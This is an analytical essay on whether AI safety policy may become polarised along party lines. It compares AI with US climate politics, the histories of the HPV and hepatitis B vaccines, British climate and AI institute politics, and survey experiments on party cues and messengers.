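The evidence most relevant to AI safety's early advocates comes from Merkley and Stecula's *Party Cues in the News* (2020). They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into quarterly measures of climate scepticism for 2001 to 2014 and annual measures for 1986 to 2014. They then used software to count how often news stories carried messages from each party's politicians, and tested whether changes in those messages came before changes in opinion. Scepticism among Republicans rose after Democratic messages in favour of climate science became more frequent. Changes in opinion did not predict later changes in the messages, according to Big Think's account of the study.

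Republicans heard far more about climate change from Democrats than from their own party. Merkley and Stecula report that Democratic politicians appeared in more than half of climate stories at some points, and that between 90 and 100 percent of their messages since the 1990s supported climate science or action to limit warming. Republican messages were rarer and less consistent. Under Bush, fewer than 20 percent cast doubt on the science. Opposition became common only under Obama, and during his second term more than 40 percent of Republican messages rejected either the science or the policies.

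Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants saw a statement about the scientific consensus, endorsed by either Democratic or Republican politicians. Republicans who saw Democrats endorse the science reported more scepticism. This is better evidence of cause than the time series because the messages were assigned at random. However, participants saw only one message, in an artificial setting, and Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample.

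A larger weakness of the time series is that Republican opinion could fall after Democratic messages even if the messages didn't cause the drop. A serious climate bill makes Democrats talk more, but it also sets off talk-radio campaigns, industry lobbying and warnings about energy prices, any of which could lower Republican opinion.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, agrees that political leaders drove opinion but puts more weight on what conservatives heard from other conservatives. The study compares climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' scepticism about climate change, but it had no effect on their views of evolution. A general distrust of science would not explain this difference.

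Tesler found that in the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a party issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. The United States was also the only country studied in which interest in politics went with more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. A survey experiment suggested that Americans would be less sceptical if more Republicans in Congress accepted that people are causing the warming. If Merkley and Stecula are right, prominent Democratic supporters damage the advocates' cause, but if Tesler is right, their prominence matters less as long as Republican leaders agree with them.

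Both studies fit Guber's finding that Democrats and Republicans who said they understood global warming well were much further apart than those who said they did not. McCright and Dunlap found the same pattern in ten years of polls. Among conservatives, 46 percent of those who claimed less understanding thought the effects of global warming had begun, compared with 36 percent of those who claimed to understand it very well. Guber concludes that campaigns that assume awareness produces concern, including Gore's, may achieve little.

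### What raises concern overall

A messenger who puts off one party's voters may still raise national concern. *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, compared the effects of extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, the economy, advocacy and politicians' behaviour on quarterly changes in national concern between 2002 and 2010. Politicians and the economy mattered most. According to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, the two strongest influences were statements by Democrats in Congress, which raised concern, and Republican votes in Congress, which lowered it. Scientific information and extreme weather had minimal effects, although weather did matter when two of the researchers extended the series to 2013.

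This is compatible with Merkley and Stecula's results, since the same speech can persuade more Democrats and independents than it repels Republicans. The Gallup figures up to 2008 fit that account well, as the Democratic share rose 30 points while the Republican share fell only about 5. That pattern helps a campaign that needs a national majority but hurts one that needs Republican senators.

In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Brulle and Jenkins argue that education alone will not produce action against vested economic interests, and that mobilisation and activism ultimately settle political conflicts. They did not conclude that advocates should avoid conflict. Merkley and Stecula argue that climate policy is unlikely to last without Republican support because of the Senate and the courts. The two pairs agree on much of the evidence but disagree about whether one party can win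 often enough to make climate policy last.

### Industry money and organised opposition

McCright and Dunlap describe how conservative foundations and think tanks, with support from oil and coal companies, organised a countermovement in the early 1990s to challenge the evidence for global warming. The groups were responding partly to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which they saw as a threat to free markets. They promoted a small number of scientists who rejected the mainstream view, and reporters who wanted to present both sides gave those scientists more attention than their research justified. After 1994, Republican committee chairs also had these scientists testify at congressional hearings.

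That history shows that the campaign existed and that Republican politicians used its arguments. It is harder to show how much the campaign changed voters' minds. McCright and Dunlap's statistics measure the widening gap and the effects of party, ideology and education, but not exposure to the campaign.

Merkley and Stecula found that news coverage exposed the public to little climate denial. People and organisations that denied climate science appeared in no more than 25 percent of the climate stories they studied from 1984 to 2014. Industry groups denied the science in only 16 percent of their messages, mostly around the time of the Kyoto Protocol. Stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from about 45 percent of coverage in 1997 to about 10 percent in 2014, while the partisan gap was growing. George Marshall, a writer on climate communication, argued in a reply in the Breakthrough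 Institute's *Debate* that a confident performer with a good story will persuade more people than a nervous scientist who adds caveats. If he is right, counting appearances understates the sceptics' influence.

Industry more plausibly influenced voters through politicians, as in the coalition theory of Bawn and colleagues. Donors and think tanks did not need to reach voters directly if they could make Republican leaders unwilling to support emissions limits. Republican voters would then hear their own leaders oppose the limits, or at least not hear them express support. Merkley and Stecula accept that the campaign may have influenced Republican office holders. The two explanations therefore conflict less than their advocates suggest, and we cannot determine from opinion polls how much each contributed.

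### Dislike of the remedies

Some Republicans may have doubted climate change because they disliked what Democrats proposed to do about it. In an experiment in *Solution Aversion* (2014), the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay had people read the same scientific forecast of rising temperatures, followed by remedies based on either regulation or the free market. About 55 percent of Republicans accepted the forecast after reading about market remedies, compared with 22 percent after reading about regulation.

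McCright and Dunlap's results also suggest that principles mattered. Conservatives were more sceptical than liberals even after controlling for party, as we would expect if people who dislike market regulation and binding treaties resist evidence that seems to require them.

Conservative principles don't easily explain the timing, though. Conservatives also disliked regulation in 1990, when they were about as worried as anyone else about global warming. The conflict with their principles may have become obvious only when Kyoto and later Waxman-Markey attached specific costs to a general concern. But Waxman-Markey relied on permit trading, a relatively conservative remedy. George H. W. Bush had signed a similar scheme into law for the pollution that causes acid rain, and McCain had campaigned on one for carbon. It is hard to explain why Republicans rejected permit trading in 2009 unless it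 was partly because a Democratic president was proposing it.

Guber's comparisons show that by 2010 Democrats and Republicans also differed about air pollution, toxic waste and the loss of rainforests, though less sharply than about climate. Explanations specific to climate, such as Gore's film, do not easily explain those differences. *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics* (Antonio and Brulle, 2011) connects the climate split to the wider polarization of American politics. Some of the climate gap would probably have appeared no matter who spoke for the issue.

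### Trump's effect

Donald Trump's presidency is a useful test of party influence because he called global warming a hoax and had enormous authority among Republicans. *Elite cues and public climate attitudes* (2025) uses it to study whether ordinary citizens follow leaders they agree with. *Backlash or reinforcement* examines how his 2017 inauguration changed the link between party identity and climate beliefs, including among Democrats and independents.

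Gallup's polls suggest that worry about climate change shifted more among Trump's opponents than among his supporters. From 2009 to 2016 an average of 49 percent of Democrats worried a great deal about climate change, and since 2017 the average has been 69 percent. The Republican average fell only from 15 to 11 percent. In *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern About Global Warming*, Norman (2017) reported a nine-point rise among Democrats in a single year and no rise among Republicans. The Democratic change looks like the reaction that Merkley and Stecula found in Republicans, but in the opposite direction. But worry among independents also rose, by 16 points on average, so dislike of the other party's president is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

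Republican worry about global warming was also already so low by 2017 that it could not fall much further. In 2026 it reached a record low of 6 percent, yet the share of Republicans who said the news exaggerates global warming fell from 78 to 71 percent within a year. Republicans did not become more sceptical on every question under a hostile president from their own party.

### What polarization cost

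Since Waxman-Markey failed, presidents have set much of American climate policy through regulations and international commitments that their successors could reverse. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama and again under Biden, and Trump withdrew from it both times.

Democrats passed the largest US climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022 without a Republican vote in either house. Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. Democrats used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority and favours taxes and spending over direct limits on emissions. Early official estimates put the climate and energy provisions at about $370 billion over ten years, mostly in tax credits.

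Republicans used the same procedure to undo much of it in July 2025, again with a vice president breaking a tie in the Senate. Their tax and spending law treated the main parts very differently:

| Part of the 2022 law | What the July 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Tax credits for buying electric vehicles | Ended after September 2025 |
| Tax credits for home solar panels and efficiency improvements | Ended after 2025 |
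| Tax credits for wind and solar power plants | Ended, except for projects that start construction by July 4, 2026 or operate by the end of 2027 |
| $27 billion fund for clean energy lending and grants | Repealed, with uncommitted money returned to the Treasury |
| Charge on oil and gas companies' methane leaks | Postponed to 2034 |
| Tax credits for nuclear, geothermal and battery storage projects | Kept into the 2030s, with new limits on ties to China and some other countries |
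| Tax credits for capturing carbon dioxide | Kept, and raised for some uses |
| Tax credit for low-carbon fuels | Extended to 2029, with changed rules |
| Medicare's power to negotiate drug prices | Kept, with more drugs exempt |

Every part of the 2022 law passed on the same party-line votes, so partisan passage cannot explain why some parts survived. The surviving energy credits had supporters whom Republicans cared about, including nuclear companies, oil companies that invest in carbon capture and farmers who grow crops for fuel. Medicare drug price negotiation, which also survived, was popular and saved the government money. Local benefits gave weaker protection. Eighteen House Republicans, many with new factories in their districts, asked their Speaker in 2024 not to repeal the energy credits outright, but nearly all those still in Congress voted for the 2025 law. Republicans also needed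 money for tax cuts, and ending credits was one way to raise it.

A more modest climate measure won support from both parties. In December 2020 Congress passed, and Trump signed, a law to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases found in refrigerators and air conditioners, by 85 percent over 15 years. Manufacturers wanted the law because they already had substitutes to sell. In September 2022, a month after the Inflation Reduction Act passed, 21 Republican senators voted to ratify the international agreement on the same gases. Cross-party action on climate was therefore still possible when industry supported the rule and voters barely noticed it, even though the partisan gap in opinion was close to its widest.

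The total harm from polarization is hard to estimate. A less polarized Congress might have passed a lasting carbon cap in 2010, or nothing, as the 95–0 vote in 1997 suggests. Even a law that lost many of its main provisions after three years paid for power plants and factories that remain.

### How far the analogy with AI goes

AI resembles climate change in ways that make party cues powerful. Both subjects are technical, and most people cannot check the experts' claims. In both cases, advocates ask the government to restrain profitable businesses because of harms that most voters have not experienced. Opponents of strict AI rules also repeat the argument behind Byrd-Hagel almost unchanged, saying that the United States would bind itself while China went ahead.

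Coal, oil and gas companies employed workers, paid taxes and had loyal politicians in many states long before anyone proposed to limit emissions, which is one reason 44 Democrats opposed the Waxman-Markey climate bill. By contrast, only a few companies develop the most powerful AI models, and they employ far fewer people, so a rule for them alone would affect fewer districts. That advantage may shrink as data centres spread and other businesses come to depend on AI, which is a reason to legislate early.

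The remedies for AI risk may also be easier to accept than those for climate change. Cutting emissions changes how people drive, heat their homes and generate electricity, while requiring a handful of developers to test their models would barely affect most voters. If dislike of the remedies was a main cause of the partisan split over climate, narrow AI rules should divide people less. A long halt to AI development would not have this advantage, because many people would think it made them worse off.

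Harm from AI could be easier to see than harm from climate change. Global warming raises the odds of damage over decades, and people have to infer its role in any particular storm or heatwave. An AI system that helped to shut down a hospital network could leave records of what it did. But visible harm does not guarantee agreement. Merkley and Stecula note that Republican leaders first dismissed the coronavirus, then took it seriously as it spread, and that the parties' messages soon diverged again while people were dying. After an AI disaster, politicians could agree on what had happened and still argue over whether to blame the developer, the user or the victim's poor security.

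The most unusual difference is that leaders of AI companies have themselves warned of catastrophe. Their warnings give the risk prominent messengers who are not politicians and make an industry campaign of denial less likely. They also lead people to suspect that the leaders are advertising their products or seeking rules that would burden smaller rivals. And the climate record suggests that a company's acceptance of a risk achieves little by itself. McCright and Dunlap report that many fossil-fuel companies stopped attacking climate science after Kyoto. The partisan gap kept growing anyway. ExxonMobil endorsed a carbon tax, but in 2021 one of its lobbyists said on a secretly recorded call that such a tax would never happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. The chief executive disowned the remarks, but Congress has still not passed a carbon tax.

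## Issues that did and did not divide the parties

Americans divided over climate change while a costly treaty, a famous Democratic campaigner, an industry campaign and a new president's bill were all influencing opinion. That history alone cannot show which of them mattered most, but comparing it with issues that entered politics in other ways can help. The histories of two vaccines in the United States provide evidence on whether the way a policy is introduced makes a difference, and British politics provides evidence on whether an issue is less likely to become partisan when the right takes it up first.

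### Two vaccines against cancer

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) are both sexually transmitted infections that can cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV mainly in the cervix. In the 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended vaccinating all children against hepatitis B. State health officials then added the vaccine to those required for school, mostly using powers that legislatures had given them long before, and hardly anyone objected.

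The HPV vaccine fared very differently. In 2006 federal regulators approved Gardasil, made by the drug company Merck, and the CDC recommended it for girls aged 11 and 12. Dozens of state legislatures considered requiring it for school, and nearly all rejected the idea.

Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, blames the way Merck introduced its vaccine. The company asked for fast-track approval, which regulators reserve for treatments of serious diseases. Only women faced a recognised risk serious enough to qualify, so the first approval covered only females. Merck then lobbied legislatures across the country for school mandates instead of waiting for health officials to act. Kahan thinks the company wanted to dominate the market before GlaxoSmithKline's rival vaccine arrived.

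Kahan and Landrum (2017) argue in *A Tale of Two Vaccines* that Merck's choice of allies made things worse. Merck paid Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion, to lobby for the mandates. It also gave money to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with religious conservatives. Perry ordered the vaccination of schoolgirls, reporters found the donations, and the Texas legislature overturned the order before anyone had received a shot under it. Groups on the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval if nobody tried to make it compulsory.

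If Merck had waited about three years, regulators would probably have approved the HPV vaccine for both sexes at once. Most parents would then have heard about it from their child's doctor, as they had with the hepatitis B vaccine, rather than from news about a political fight. While legislatures argued over the HPV vaccine, hepatitis B vaccination stayed at around 90 percent. By 2013, only 33 percent of adolescent girls and 7 percent of boys had completed the HPV series.

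*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn’t, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2010) provides the best evidence for the psychological part of this argument. It reports an experiment with about 1,500 American adults. People who valued traditional gender roles and individual autonomy tended to think the vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, and people with egalitarian and communal values tended to think the opposite. Balanced information increased the disagreement between the two groups. The researchers then attributed the arguments to fictional experts with recognisable cultural outlooks. Disagreement grew when participants saw an expert who shared their values defend the view they already leaned towards and an expert with opposing values attack it. The disagreement disappeared when the experts swapped sides.

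This evidence supports the idea of identity-protective cognition, but it concerns only how people react to signs of conflict over HPV. It cannot show that Merck's campaign caused the conflict, or that a quieter introduction would have avoided it.

The obvious rival explanation is sexual morality. Kahan calls it "not wrong" but "incomplete", because hepatitis B is sexually transmitted too. However, hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, and doctors now usually vaccinate infants against it, so a parent can agree to the shot without thinking about sex. That is much harder with a vaccine for 11-year-old girls against a virus that spreads almost entirely through sexual contact. Kahan is more convincing when he points out that the fast-track application made the vaccine girls-only, so the route itself caused some of the moral objection.

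Policy makers and doctors quoted in *Barriers and facilitators to HPV vaccination of young women in high-income countries* doubted that schools should require the HPV vaccine, because children do not catch the virus in a classroom. But children rarely catch hepatitis B there either, so their objection does not explain why states treated the two vaccines differently.

In 2015 Rhode Island required the HPV vaccine through its health department, as had been done with hepatitis B. This is the closest thing to a test of Kahan's advice, though an easy one because the state is heavily Democratic. *Understanding parents' views toward the newly enacted HPV vaccine school entry policy* lists only Virginia, Hawaii, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia as other places with a requirement. Health workers interviewed for *Context-specific strategies for enhancing HPV vaccination*, published in 2026,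 still reported fears about promiscuity and political opposition to mandates. If the vaccine's bad introduction is the cause, its effects have lasted twenty years. Vaccination has spread more widely than the mandates. *Perceptions of a State-Level HPV Vaccine Mandate and Exemption Option* gives a completion rate of 63 percent among adolescents, although part of the increase comes from a 2016 change that reduced the number of doses for younger children.

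Hepatitis B vaccination also had a quiet start and was almost universally accepted for about three decades, but a change of administration reopened the matter. In December 2025 the CDC's vaccine advisers, whom Trump's health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had chosen, voted to stop recommending a first dose at birth for every baby.

AI safety advocates could not copy the hepatitis B route. State health officials already had the legal power to add a vaccine to the list of required vaccines, but no American agency has an equally settled power to make AI developers test their models. A lasting requirement therefore has to go through a legislature, where Merck's trouble began.

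### Climate policy in Britain

British climate policy is a better test than Perry's failure of whether conservative advocates can keep an issue from becoming partisan, because the donations discredited Perry. Margaret Thatcher, the Conservative prime minister, spoke about climate change at the United Nations in 1989, before most world leaders had paid the issue much attention. Her party also contributed a lot to the climate law that followed nearly two decades later.

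Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) traces the Climate Change Act to a bill that two Friends of the Earth campaigners drafted in 2005. An MP from each of the three main parties introduced it, and 412 MPs eventually supported the campaign. Tony Blair's Labour government resisted. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005, after the party's third election defeat in a row, and wanted to make the party look more moderate. He published his own draft bill in September 2006 and pressed Blair in Parliament to say whether the government would legislate. A former aide recalled that David Miliband, the environment secretary, thought Labour could not be the only major party against the bill. The government announced its own bill in November 2006.

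In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for Britain's Climate Change Act, including 131 Conservatives, and five Conservatives voted against. The Act set a legally binding target for 2050, with five-year limits on emissions along the way. Cameron had spoken up for it first, and Labour moved towards him because both parties wanted the same voters. This counts against the theory in *Trying for Five Minutes on AI Strategy* that the first party to speak up pushes the other away. More than 100 organisations and a rock star campaigned publicly for the Act, so publicity alone did not divide the parties.

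In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target from an 80 percent cut in emissions to net zero. The consensus weakened in 2023, when Rishi Sunak, a later Conservative prime minister, relaxed some of the policies for reaching it. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, by then leading the Conservatives in opposition, promised to repeal the whole Act. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) blamed the law for high energy bills and lost industry, but denied that the party was giving up on climate change. May called the plan a "retrograde step". Claire Coutinho, the party's energy spokeswoman, attacked the Act, although 18 months earlier she had affirmed the government's "unwavering commitment" to its targets.

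Two changes help to explain the reversal. Energy prices had jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Cameron had used climate policy to win over the centre, but the Conservatives were now losing voters to Reform UK, a party further to the right that led the polls and promised to abandon net zero. After these changes, Thatcher's speech and Cameron's bill gave Badenoch little reason to hold the old position.

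The Conservatives' early support seems to have delayed a split rather than prevented it. The delay was still very valuable, since the Act lasted through 14 years of Conservative-led government and Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024. A British government with a working majority in the House of Commons can repeal almost any law, because the House of Lords can usually only delay a bill. The Act therefore survived because Conservative leaders chose to keep it, which makes its survival stronger evidence for the value of cross-party support than the survival of a similar law in Washington would be.

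It is less clear how much of that was due to Thatcher or Cameron. Most of Britain's coal mines had closed well before 2008, so fewer workers and MPs had reason to resist climate action. The United States also had prominent Republican advocates of climate action, including John McCain, but they did not keep their party in favor of it.

### The British AI institute under two parties

The British government's work on AI safety also began under the Conservatives. Sunak's government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and founded the AI Safety Institute to test the most powerful models. CMS's *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024) describes the government's approach as "pro-innovation", with no AI-specific law and no new regulator.

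Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security, a few months before the Trump administration took "safety" out of the name of the American equivalent. The British institute did not shrink. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its annual budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart. It was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), which credits several Conservative and Labour governments with building up British expertise.

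Some people who worked on AI under the Conservatives also did so under Labour. Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street. In November 2026, as a director of the institute, he and Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham, the Labour prime minister since July, read parts of it to a committee of MPs and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He promised to chair a cabinet committee on AI and to seek an international agreement on human control through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027.

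The parties' stated policies on AI law differ. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, while the Liberal Democrats wanted a broader framework covering all sectors. The difference has been small in practice because Labour has not passed its rules. In *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, Hansen complains from the left that Labour soon dropped the pledge in favour of much weaker arrangements. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that by September 2026 officials were threatening AI developers with legislation if they were not open about new models.

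The sharper arguments in 2026 were inside Labour. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill defines this as an AI system that could seriously damage British security by disabling or getting around human authorities. More than 70 members of both houses asked Burnham to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians among them. The government refused. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster but also wanted to avoid "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, criticised Burnham for not joining more than 20 countries in a plan for global rules.

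The Conservatives have pushed in the same direction at times. In a January 2026 debate, the Conservative peer Viscount Camrose asked whether Labour was doing enough to lead the global AI safety agenda (Parallel Parliament, 2026). One peer's question does not establish his party's policy, but it is some evidence that the Conservatives do not regard AI safety as Labour's cause.

This agreement has faced little pressure so far. The institute relies on developers' cooperation and cannot stop them from releasing a model, so companies have had little reason to organise against it. A binding rule that delayed a product would be a harder test, especially if Washington objected. Reform UK's position is also uncertain. *UK Compass* reports that presenting AI regulation as a curb on billionaires' power was the only message tested that appealed to both Green and Reform voters, but disliking billionaires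 does not imply support for catastrophic-risk policy.

### Five cases side by side

| Case | First advocates | Organised opposition | Salience | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine, US | Health officials | Very little | Low | Routine for about 30 years, reopened in 2025 |
| HPV vaccine, US | Merck and its paid allies, health officials | Religious conservatives, mainly against mandates | High in 2006–07 | Cultural conflict, few mandates |
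| Climate policy, US | Scientists and politicians, later mostly Democrats | Fossil-fuel companies, conservative think tanks | Rose with Kyoto and again in 2006–09 | Very wide partisan gap |
| Climate policy, Britain | Thatcher, campaigners, Cameron | Little in 2008, strong by 2025 | High in 2006–08 | Near-unanimous law, consensus lost after 17 years |
| AI safety, Britain | Sunak's government | Little so far | Low until 2026 | Institute kept by Labour, no binding law |

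Organised opposition is a better guide than public attention to which issues divided the parties. The British climate campaign got plenty of attention and still produced a near-unanimous vote. But opposition may be partly a result of polarisation, because politicians who see their voters turning against a policy have more reason to fight it.

Cameron's campaign shows that a party does not always reject an issue its rival has taken up, and Badenoch's pledge shows that support from the right can end. But five cases are too few to estimate how likely either result is for AI in the United States. If four features mattered and each were either present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and five cases could cover at most five. No two of these cases differ in just one respect, and the British pair are not really independent because they involve the same parties and Parliament.

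The comparison also depends on when it is made. In 2019, this table would have listed British climate policy as a lasting success. The British AI institute is only three years old, and every major party still supported the Climate Change Act three years after it passed.

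## Experiments on party labels and messengers

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a party's name because researchers assign people to groups at random and change only the policy's sponsor. Comparing the histories of vaccines and climate laws cannot isolate this effect, because they differ in many other ways. If 60 percent of Republicans support a testing rule with no named sponsor, and 48 percent support it when Democrats are named as sponsors, the label has reduced their support by 12 points.

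An experiment that compares only a Democratic version of a policy with a Republican one will show a difference if people like their own party's proposals, even if the other party's name does not bother them. Those who worry about AI safety's early advocates fear that a link with Democrats will repel Republicans. Testing this requires comparing Republicans' support for the Democratic version with their support for a version with no sponsor.

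### The same policy from different parties

In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen had liberal and conservative students read about a welfare programme that was either very generous or very harsh. With no party named, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen told them which party supported the programme, liberals supported even harsh benefits if Democrats had endorsed them, and conservatives supported even generous ones if Republicans had. The programme's details no longer made a detectable difference, but the students still believed that those details had decided their opinion.

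A label can hardly have a larger effect than that, but Cohen's samples were small, and students have little reason to think hard about an invented programme.

Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope's *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019) surveyed about 1,300 Americans in January 2017 on ten policies, such as the minimum wage, on which Donald Trump had expressed both liberal and conservative views. Republicans who read that Trump held the liberal view were roughly 15 points more likely to support it than those who read nothing about him. Self-described conservatives were among the most likely to follow him, which is evidence against the view that their positions come mainly from conservative principles.

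People who knew little about politics also followed Trump readily. In polls on climate change, by contrast, the parties' best-informed supporters disagree most. These results are compatible because everyone in an experiment is told where a politician stands, while in ordinary life that information reaches mostly people who follow the news.

In *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (2018), Leaf Van Boven, Phillip Ehret and David Sherman asked a national panel of Americans about two climate policies, emissions trading and a carbon tax whose revenue would go back to taxpayers, and varied which party proposed them. Democrats and Republicans both preferred their own party's proposals, whether the policy was emissions trading, which is usually associated with liberals, or the tax, which was designed to appeal to conservatives. Four former members of Congress described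 the same habit among politicians. People also exaggerated how much the parties disagreed about climate change, which can discourage them from admitting that they agree with the other side.

### One decision, two presidents

The most direct test of how naming an administration affects opinion used the federal approval of an antibiotic for citrus trees. Citrus greening, an incurable bacterial disease, has helped to cut Florida's citrus production by about 90 percent since 2005. In January 2021, days before Trump's first term ended, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved spraying citrus trees with streptomycin, which doctors also give to people. Campaigners sued in March, after Joe Biden had become president, and the agency defended the approval in court with the same scientific evidence. Researchers could therefore truthfully attribute the same arguments to either administration.

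Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, did this with 5,566 Democrats recruited online in spring 2024. Everyone read about the disease and the spraying. Two groups, each 40 percent of the sample, then read the opponents' objections and the EPA's reply beside a photograph of Trump or Biden. The remaining 20 percent read neither and saw no president.

| Outcome | Trump named | Biden named | No arguments, no president |
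|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted spraying to stay legal | 21.1% | 28.6% | 46.9% |
| Share of a $1 bonus given to a group that opposes spraying | 39.4% | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| Average value placed on an $8 orange juice gift card | $1.69 | $1.61 | $1.64 |

Trump's name lowered support for the spraying by 7.5 points compared with Biden's, a drop of about 26 percent. It also lowered trust in the agency's evaluation by 0.37 of a standard deviation, although both groups had read the same evidence. Participants donated real money, and the average donations in the two groups differed by only about 5 cents. A seemingly unrelated grocery survey three days later found no overall effect on what people would pay for orange juice.

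The president's name also changed people's estimates of support within their own party. Those who read about Biden guessed that 52 percent of Democrats supported the spraying, while those who read about Trump guessed 34 percent. Naming the EPA instead of "the relevant regulatory agency" made no difference, so the agency's reputation does not explain the result.

The arguments appear to have affected support more than which president was named. Even with Biden's name attached, support was 18 points lower among people who had read the objections and the reply than among those who had read neither. That gap is more than twice the difference made by changing the president's name.

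Three features limit what we can learn about AI from the experiment. It included no Republicans, because the recruitment platform did not have enough of them. No group read the arguments without a president's name, so we cannot tell whether Trump's name repelled Democrats or Biden's reassured them. The EPA was also assuring people that a product was safe, so distrust of the president made them more cautious. A Republican who distrusted a Democratic administration might likewise doubt its assurance that an AI model was safe, and want stricter rules. Distrust would hurt AI safety if the administration instead warned that a model was dangerous.

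The result is still useful because the subject, like AI testing, was technical and unfamiliar. Participants rated their familiarity with the spraying at about 15 out of 100. Agencies also have little chance of keeping the president out of news about their regulations. Burnitt and colleagues searched television news transcripts from 2009 to 2024 and found that programmes mentioning an agency's regulation named the administration within the same 15 seconds in 37 percent of cases.

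### When labels matter less

The effect of party cues on one issue may not carry over to AI. In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects* (2022), Ben Tappin reanalysed earlier data and ran a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. The strength of the cues varied a great deal between issues. Tappin estimated that this variation was between a third and two thirds as large as the variation among published studies. Researchers can therefore reach quite different conclusions about how loyal voters are to their party, depending on which issue they choose.

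How much people care about an issue is probably one reason party cues affect some attitudes more than others. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* cites work by Kevin Arceneaux in which cues had little effect on attitudes to abortion. It also describes a study of Hurricane Katrina in which people blamed officials of the opposing party, but did so less when they learned what each official's job was. After an AI disaster, a clear account of who was responsible for what might similarly limit partisan blame.

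Party labels may have little effect on opinions about AI policy while the issue is new, even though people do not yet have the settled views that protect abortion from cues. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (2017), Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders tested politicians' messages on a range of international issues. The speaker's party mattered a great deal on issues that already divided the public by party. On other issues, people tended to learn from the message whichever party it came from, since someone who does not see an issue as a party dispute has little reason to discount a speaker from the other side.

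AI policy began without established party cues. *How new issues become polarized* attributes early bipartisan support among legislators partly to this. If Guisinger and Saunders are right, a Democratic senator's warning about AI could raise concern among Republicans at first but put them off later, once they associate such warnings with Democrats. Advocates would then have good reason to speak out during the early period, through messengers from either party.

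Information can also reduce the influence of party cues after people know where their party stands. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) summarises a study by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague, which found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging them to think harder about politics made no measurable difference.

In a 2023 experiment with 4,531 Americans, Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether 48 persuasive messages on 24 issues still worked when party leaders opposed them. Trump's or Biden's position often moved his own supporters more than the messages did. But the messages were about as persuasive when the leader opposed them as when participants weren't told his position. The two effects seemed to add together. For example, if an argument for a testing rule raised Republican support by 5 points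 and a Republican president's opposition lowered it by 8, support would fall by 3 points instead of 8.

That finding is hard to reconcile with a strong form of Kahan's theory that people dismiss evidence against their group's position. It fits better with the view that voters treat a leader's opinion as one important piece of information among others.

Party cues may also be weaker outside experiments. Participants usually read a short, artificial description that includes few facts besides the party's position. News reports give more detail about the policy, and Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that cues in such reports barely changed most people's policy views. However, voters may hear the same cue hundreds of times over several years, and an experiment with a single article cannot measure the cumulative effect.

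### Disliking the remedy

Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt a problem because one dislikes the proposed solutions. The standard evidence for it is Campbell and Kay's climate experiment, in which Republicans were far more willing to accept a warming forecast when it came with free-market remedies. Democrats' belief in the forecast did not depend on the remedy in the same way. But Campbell and Kay also found solution aversion on the other side. In another study, people who favoured gun control thought violent burglary was a less serious problem when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

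If people respond to AI proposals the same way, a call to halt development could make some of them doubt that AI systems are dangerous. Proposing a narrower rule might then increase belief in the risk as well as support for the rule. Advocates who want a halt would gain little from this, since a narrower rule would not achieve one.

Solution aversion is hard to separate from party cues because people associate regulation with Democrats and free markets with Republicans. A Republican who reads about emissions limits may guess that Democrats proposed them, even without a party label. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the remedy and the sponsor independently, with some participants reading about Republicans proposing regulation and others about Democrats proposing a market scheme.

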